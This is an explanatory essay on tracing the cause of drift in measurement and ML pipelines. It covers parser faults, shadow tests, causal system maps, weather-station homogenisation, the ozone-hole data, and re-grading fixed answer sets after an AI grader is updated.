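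Replaying saved inputs through the pipeline is the most direct way to distinguish a change in the world from a change in the pipeline, since the saved inputs can't change. But replay would have missed the fault in the loyal customer's visit data. The parser still reads the old log format correctly, so replaying the old logs would give the same result as before. The pipeline's version records wouldn't reveal the fault either, because the update was to the app. Counting visits before and after the parser would reveal it, since 10 go in and only 4 come out. The same subtraction, inlet flow minus outlet flow, reveals a leak in a pipe.

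Uber also runs "shadow" tests, in which a new model receives the same live inputs as the current one but its predictions do not reach users. Because the inputs are the same, any difference between the two models' predictions must come from the models or the software around them, not from a change in the world. By Uber's count, more than 75% of its critical online uses had such tests in 2025.

All these comparisons use the past or another version as the standard, so they can miss a fault that was present from the start. Bajaj describes an error in TRL, a popular open-source library for training language models. One line of code replaced a separate correction for each token (a word or piece of a word) with an average over the whole text. The usual training measurements looked normal even though the calculation was wrong. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with the published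 specification of the model DeepSeek-V3.

Teams record symptoms more often than the information they need to trace them. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners. Teams in six groups tracked statistics of their models' predictions, and teams in five tracked statistics of the input features. Only two groups kept diagrams of where their data came from, two kept schemas of the source tables, and one recorded how fresh its feature tables were.

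Freshness records can also miss errors, because a table full of false values can arrive on time. At LinkedIn, an old job began to mark every record in an important table as inactive, which affected 17 other applications. Verma, Rawat and colleagues (2026) write in *Zero-Scan Data Quality* that monitoring when tables arrive would have exposed this within minutes, but that would be true only if the job also wrote at an unusual time. The column's lowest and highest values, which LinkedIn's storage format also records, would be a better clue, since both would now be "inactive".

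Engineers sometimes end an incident without finding its cause. Chen and colleagues found that code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious generative-AI incidents they studied, but only 7.6% of the fixes were code changes. Under time pressure, engineers often roll back to an earlier version. If the readings recover, the newer version was probably involved, though its fault may remain hidden until the next release.

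### Tracing a change through a map of the system

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* proposes doing these investigations in a fixed order, using a causal graph of the software and its surroundings. It builds on the method described earlier for dividing a change among causal mechanisms. In the churn example, the pipeline turns raw logs into activity features, one model uses those features to estimate the risk that a customer will leave, and a retention team decides whom to contact. A second model ranks the possible promotions. Suppose the second model's rankings suddenly change.

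The first map shows only each subsystem's final output and is used to find the responsible team. If the features are stable but the decisions about whom to contact have changed, a new company policy has probably sent the ranking model a different group of customers. If the activity features have changed, the next place to look is the data pipeline.

The second map shows the steps inside the pipeline and the conditions that affect them, such as parsing quality and the age of the data. If the change traces to parsing errors, no further search is needed. If it traces to an intermediate step but not to any recorded condition, someone has to inspect that step by hand. The change may also trace back to the daily activity counts, the first values on the map, which could be low because customers are less active or because something damaged the counts before that point.

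The third map therefore covers the outside world. It might show that customers' activity depends on their age and the quality of the service. If the service has recently been poor, that may explain the lower counts. If no known outside influence explains them, the procedure returns "Cannot Determine", because customers could be reacting to something missing from the map, such as a new product feature, or the pipeline could have an unrecorded fault.

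This verdict follows from having one count at the pipeline's input and two possible sources of change, as with the single thermometer. A more detailed map of later steps can't add a second measurement of customers' activity. The other verdicts can also be wrong. For example, a service outage may both drive customers away and stop the app from logging the remaining visits. Someone using the map would then attribute the whole drop to the outage's effect on customers, although some of it came from lost records.

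The paper proposes this method but does not test it. Planned work includes simulations with known faults, case studies in working systems and a comparison of attribution algorithms. The method also needs records that follow individual observations from the raw logs to the final decision, which the paper calls an open problem. The focus groups suggest that many teams lack even simpler records.

### Weather stations that move

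Climate scientists have dealt with the problem at the pipeline's input for much longer, and they often have a second measurement. Weather stations move, observers change the time they read the thermometer, and new instruments replace old ones. Any of these can make a temperature record jump by as much as decades of climate change would.

The usual correction, called homogenisation, compares a station with its neighbours. Suppose that station A moves from a town to a cooler airfield in 1950 and reads 0.8 degrees lower from then on. A cold year lowers all the stations' readings and largely cancels out when one record is subtracted from another, but the move does not:

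| Pair of stations | Change in the difference after 1950 |
|---|---|
| A − B | −0.8 |
| A − C | −0.8 |
| B − C | 0 |

Station A appears in both of the pairs that changed, so its record needs the correction. As with the three thermometers, the comparison identifies the one that disagrees with the other two. It works here because monthly temperatures rise and fall together over large distances. The same kind of comparison failed in the turtle-nest network, where sensors a few metres apart responded differently to the same rain.

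Nobody knows a real station's true temperature history well enough to grade corrections to its record. In *Benchmarking homogenization algorithms for monthly data* (2012), Venema, Mestre and colleagues therefore created artificial station networks and inserted breaks into them. Participants submitted 25 sets of corrected data before learning where the breaks were. Most methods improved the temperature records, but only the best ones improved the rainfall records. Automatic methods could do as well as those that relied on expert decisions. This is better evidence than a test by a method's own designers because the participants could not tune their methods to the answers, but it still depends on how realistic the artificial breaks were.

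Comparing neighbouring stations is less useful when they all change at once. From the mid-1980s, many US stations replaced glass thermometers with electronic ones, which read lower daily maximums and higher daily minimums. If every station had switched on the same day, the differences between stations would have stayed the same. The stations switched at different times, so comparison could still find many of the changes. Williams, Menne and Thorne tested the US correction program on artificial records in *Benchmarking the performance of pairwise homogenization of surface temperatures in the United States* (2012). When most of the inserted errors had the same sign, every version of the program removed only part of the error. They concluded that the corrected US records probably still understate the warming of daily maximums.

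### The ozone values that looked like errors

When Antarctic ozone values fell in 1983, the satellite team first suspected its sensor, and it had only one current ground record to check the readings against. Its software flagged values below 180 Dobson units as suspect, and the team kept and investigated them. The popular story that the software discarded these values, and so hid the ozone hole, is wrong.

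In 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over Halley, on the Antarctic coast, had fallen by roughly a third. They used records from ground instruments going back to the 1950s. Satellite data then showed that the loss covered the whole region.

Treating values below 180 as errors was reasonable as long as nobody had observed a true value that low. But the threshold could not distinguish a broken instrument from an atmosphere unlike any measured before. Keeping the flagged values allowed the initial suspicion that they were errors to be corrected later, which would have been impossible if the program had deleted them or replaced them with a typical value.

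### When an AI model does the grading

Many developers now have one AI model grade the answers of another, which makes the grader part of their sensing apparatus. When the grader's provider updates it, scores can change even if the answers have not. Bajaj lists such updates among the causes of drift that a team may be unable to see, because the provider can make them without telling anyone.

The remedy is a form of replay. The team keeps a fixed set of answers and grades it again with the new grader. Suppose the average score for a company's answers rises from 7.0 to 8.1 in a month in which both the answers and the grader changed. Grading both sets of answers with both graders might give:

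| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| New answers | 7.4 | 8.1 |

The unchanged old answers scored 0.6 points higher under the new grader, so at least that part of the rise came from the grader. The change in answers accounts for 0.4 points under the old grader and 0.5 under the new one. If the provider has withdrawn the old grader, its stored scores still fill the first row, but nobody can obtain the 7.4, which requires running the old grader on the new answers.

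Grades are also somewhat random. If the difference between two gradings of the same answer has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average difference over 100 answers has a standard error of 0.1. A shift of 0.6 in the average would then be unmistakable, but a shift of 0.1 could easily be chance.

An unchanged average on the fixed set rules out a general change in strictness only for answers like those in the set. For example, a new grader might favour long answers, which a fixed set of short ones would not reveal. The averages also can't show which grader is better. To find that out, people who did not use either grader need to score some of the answers.

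The program around the grader can also change. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) examined reported problems in software for evaluating AI models. Of those caused by algorithm errors, 43.3% arose in scoring individual answers and another 11.0% in combining the scores. Grading the fixed set again would reveal a new error of this kind but would not show whether the program or the grader had changed. If the team has also stored the grader's original replies, it can rerun only the scoring program on them, and any difference in scores must then come from the program.

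Steady scores can be misleading too. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. The accuracy score did not measure variety, so detecting the drop required comparing the answers themselves rather than grading old ones again.
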